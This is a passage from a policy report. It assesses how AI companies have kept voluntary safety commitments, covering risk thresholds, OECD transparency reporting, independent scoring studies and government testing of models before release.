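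The other example is Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The Seoul companies had agreed that thresholds should be checkable, but Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that "it is hard to be confident" whether a model passes its lower threshold. It also wrote that many models already met the higher threshold if the wording was taken literally, and that it would probably revise the text. This suggests that an outsider would have little chance of checking either threshold.

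The main argument against setting common limits in May 2024 is that nobody knew enough to do so. Tech Monitor reported at the time that the signatories had not agreed a precise shared definition, although they had promised to take outside advice, which the UK government expected to come from governments and AI safety institutes. Ministers acknowledged in Seoul that they needed more data on some of the risks, and the companies gave "the evolving state of the science" as the reason their approaches might change. A fixed number chosen in 2024 might have been badly wrong, and companies might have kept to it because it was official.

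Anterola and colleagues' own attempt to design common thresholds partly supports this reply. They estimate the yearly harm from misuse by multiplying the number of attempted attacks by the chance of success and the harm from each success. They calculate this with and without AI, and take the difference as the harm AI adds. For cyberattacks, they estimate that public access to the most advanced models would add about $68 billion of harm a year, far above the $1 billion reference point they take from California's law. Many of the inputs are their own assumptions, so the total is only an illustration, but their proposed threshold does not depend on it. Extra safeguards would begin as soon as a model completed the simulated attack even once within a set computing budget. Both of the April models would have met this threshold. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to propose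 any number.

At the end of the Seoul summit, Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said in the UK government's press release that companies would set the limits beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would decide where risks become severe. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the governments' plan as a sign that they were willing to challenge the companies' own limits. The plan has become less convincing with time, because there was still no authoritative and generally accepted set of thresholds by January 2026, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still classed the subject as an emerging area and the companies' frameworks as "industry-led attempts".

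Unsettled science is a good reason to let thresholds change, but a much weaker reason to let each company decide alone whether its model has crossed one. Independent testers can check a result even while experts disagree about where the limit should be. The Seoul text provides for outside testing only "as appropriate". California's law does not solve this problem, because it holds each developer only to its own framework.

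## What companies did afterwards: their own reports and outside scores

Of the four agreements, only the Hiroshima Code has an official reporting scheme, the OECD reporting framework. For the White House and Seoul commitments, evidence of what companies did comes mostly from researchers who reviewed what the companies had published.

### How the OECD reporting framework works

As Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) explain in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, the first version of the questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections:

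- identifying and evaluating risks;
- managing risks and securing information;
- public reports on AI systems;
- internal governance and incidents;
- marking AI-generated content;
- research on safety and societal risks;
- using AI for public benefit.

Organisations decide how much to write and whether to describe one model or the whole company. They can submit a report at any time, and the OECD invites them to update it every year. The OECD publishes each report in full but does not check it, and warns that its recognition of a participant does not certify compliance with the Code. The framework therefore gives the public more information but is a weak form of monitoring.

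Twenty organisations had reported by the end of May 2025, and five more did so by the end of the year. The OECD's first analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, covers only the first twenty, according to its abstract. Those twenty included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Japanese telecoms companies, small consultancies and a Korean school.

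According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, developers of highly capable models reported setting capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Many organisations used red-teaming, and the larger technology companies had more advanced ways of assessing society-wide risks. Most told users when AI was involved, but few beyond some large companies used watermarks or similar technical markers. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish reports on their models, while those that sell to businesses mainly put the information in contracts, which outsiders normally cannot read.

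Several participants told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. This is one of the few signs that the Hiroshima process changed anything inside a company, though it is self-reported.

The participants also objected strongly to any ranking of the reports, which they thought would penalise honesty. A ranking would have been difficult anyway. Bogen and colleagues reviewed the 24 reports available by late November 2025 and found that they ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Most organisations did not clearly separate current practices from plans, and they rarely gave figures such as error rates.

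The developers of the largest models could have provided the most detail, but some mainly linked to policies they had already published. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which asked only whether an organisation did something. A company could truthfully answer that it tests its models for dangerous capabilities without saying how well the tests work.

### Version 2.0 and who has used it

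The OECD launched a second version of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026. It has more structured questions and separates model developers, application developers and organisations that only deploy AI, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The OECD (2026) wanted to make reporting easier, particularly for small and medium-sized companies.

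*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version as an improvement, noting that it includes questions on systemic risks and invites organisations to describe situations in which their systems could pose intolerable risk. But the new version does not require organisations to list the risks they face or match each safeguard to a risk, so a company could describe its whole process for managing risk without naming any specific risks.

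Their own study of public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including all of the top 100, suggests that companies seldom volunteer this information. Of the top 100, 71 reported at least one measure against AI risks, but they rarely connected it to a particular risk. Thirty-two of the 100 did not acknowledge any AI risk. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed.

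The missing question probably matters less for a company that has published a good safety framework under the Seoul commitments, because that framework should already connect risks to safeguards. It matters more for the smaller companies and deployers that the OECD hopes to attract, since most of them have no such framework.

More than 50 organisations pledged in May to use version 2.0, including Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. By 30 November the OECD had published 35 reports for 2026, but fewer than half of the organisations on the pledge list had submitted one. Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI had submitted reports. Anthropic was not on the pledge list but also reported, and Google appears to have submitted a second report. Amazon's only report was from October 2025, and Mistral AI had none.

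Six of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments have used the framework at least once: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta and xAI have never reported, and neither has Inflection AI, despite its early support for the Code.

The OECD planned to include reports received by 1 September 2026 in its next review. It does not appear to have published that review yet, so there is no official assessment of whether the new questions produced more useful answers.

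### How many companies published a safety framework

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a safety framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

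IBM and Samsung are less clear cases. IBM summarised its existing practices but did not publish a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counted neither among the twelve.

The number does not seem to have changed much since. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. It found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, and recommended that Mistral AI publish a full one. It did not assess the other four missing companies, so twelve is the latest full count, and one or two of those four may have published something since.

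The Seoul commitments require thresholds and a halt clause as well as a published framework. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere had none. Companies may define thresholds in other ways under the Seoul text, so a framework without capability thresholds can still comply, but one without any conditions for halting is hard to reconcile with the commitments.

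Even these six have not all kept their promises in the same form. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and that some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text allows a company to make changes if it explains them, so a revision is not necessarily a breach. But the halt clause has no exception for competitors, so a company that would continue because a rival had continued has changed the substance of the promise, even if it explains why.

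These documents also change quickly. Anthropic had issued five new versions of its policy in 2026 by November, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

### Scoring conduct against the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues tried to measure how far the sixteen White House signatories had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 short indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. One is whether a company has an insider threat detection programme. They then searched what each company had itself published by the end of 2024, and awarded a point for each indicator if they found enough evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

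The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points. Apple came last with 13%, but it had joined only five months before the cut-off. Every company earned a point for reporting what its models can do, which also helps to market them. None earned a point for helping citizens to understand AI.

The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.) A zero means Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have good security that it prefers not to describe. The signatories had not promised to publish their security measures, and publishing all of them could help thieves. But at least one company had published evidence on each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without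 much danger.

High scores also need careful interpretation. Marking AI-generated sound and images had the highest average, 92%, partly because eight companies received full credit for having no models that produce either. The other eight averaged 84%, still a good result.

### Scoring safety frameworks against other industries

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, scored the twelve frameworks published under the Seoul commitments. They rated each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria based on established practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing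 the process.

The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore improve their frameworks a great deal by adopting commitments their competitors have already made. To score above 54%, a company would have to write something that none of the twelve had yet written.

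The gap was widest in governance, where the median score was 20% and the best available practices would score 75%. Few companies described a senior officer responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Both are ordinary in other industries and neither depends on advances in AI science, so uncertainty about the technology is a poor reason for leaving them out.

Almost none of the twelve companies had committed to a process for finding kinds of risk that were not already on their lists, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The low scores on acceptable risk are especially relevant because setting thresholds for intolerable risk was a central promise in Seoul. Comparison with the nuclear industry does not entirely explain these scores.

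One conflict of interest affects the results, because SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check the scoring.

### Why the percentages cannot be compared

Eight companies appear in both studies. The table also gives any overall grades they received from the Future of Life Institute and their most recent reports to the OECD.

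| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Latest OECD report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C | October 2026 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ | October 2026 |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C | Probably October 2026 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not assessed | October 2026 |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not assessed | October 2025 |
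| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ | None |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not assessed | None |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not assessed | October 2026 |

OpenAI's scores of 83% and 33% measure different things, so they don't show that it kept its White House commitments much better than its Seoul commitments. Wang and colleagues compared what companies had disclosed about their conduct with what they had promised, and some of those promises were easy to keep. Stelling and colleagues compared the wording of a policy with practices that other industries took decades to develop, many of which no company had promised to adopt. A company could therefore fulfil the entire Seoul text and still get a fairly low score from SaferAI.

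Both studies' scores can also misrepresent how careful a company is. Wang and colleagues would give a low score to a careful company that published little, and Stelling and colleagues would give a high score to one that wrote strict rules and then ignored them. Stelling and colleagues mention xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

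The order of the companies is more informative than the percentages. OpenAI and Anthropic lead both studies, and Cohere is last of the eight in both. Anthropic and OpenAI also come first in the Future of Life Institute's later grades, which used a different method from either study. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including safety frameworks, safety research, present-day harms and whistleblower protection. Anthropic got the best grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI failed.

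Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study but lower in the index. Stelling and colleagues attribute a similar difference between their results and an earlier index to their narrower focus, since Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments and depends less on discretion than Google DeepMind's.

None of these scores shows that a commitment changed a company's behaviour. The seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, most of the companies the US government recruited first would have scored well even without signing.

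The case for an effect is stronger for Seoul. METR's comparison of safety policies covered three companies when it first appeared in August 2024 and twelve by December 2025. The Seoul deadline plausibly explains why companies such as Naver and G42 published a framework at all. It is a less convincing explanation for the fuller versions several companies released in 2026, because legal deadlines in the EU and the United States were approaching by then.

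### Government testing before release

The Bletchley testing agreement differed because it depended on companies giving governments access to models before their public release. Press reports in 2024 described delays in providing that access.

By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly to assess the risks. Of the sixteen White House signatories, only these two earned Wang and colleagues' point for sharing information with government. All sixteen belonged to a consortium run by the institute, but the researchers found no evidence that companies shared non-public information with the institute there.

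Google and Meta had joined the Bletchley testing agreement but did not earn the point, so outsiders had no good way to tell whether they were keeping the promise. They may still have given access, as a company may not be free to disclose what it shares with a government. The agreements themselves are also limited evidence, because they permit the institute to examine models but do not record which ones it tested or what it found.

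The Future of Life Institute based its July 2026 grades for risk assessment on six indicators, including outside testing before release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each received a C+, Meta received a D+, and the other five companies received a D- or lower. The top four had all joined the Bletchley agreement, but the grades do not separate access for governments from other kinds of testing.

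The institute also advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using new models inside the company before that use becomes widespread. The Bletchley agreement covered tests before public release, which can come after internal use is already widespread. The American review scheme of June 2026 has the same limit, since a company's staff may have been using a model for months before the company submits it.
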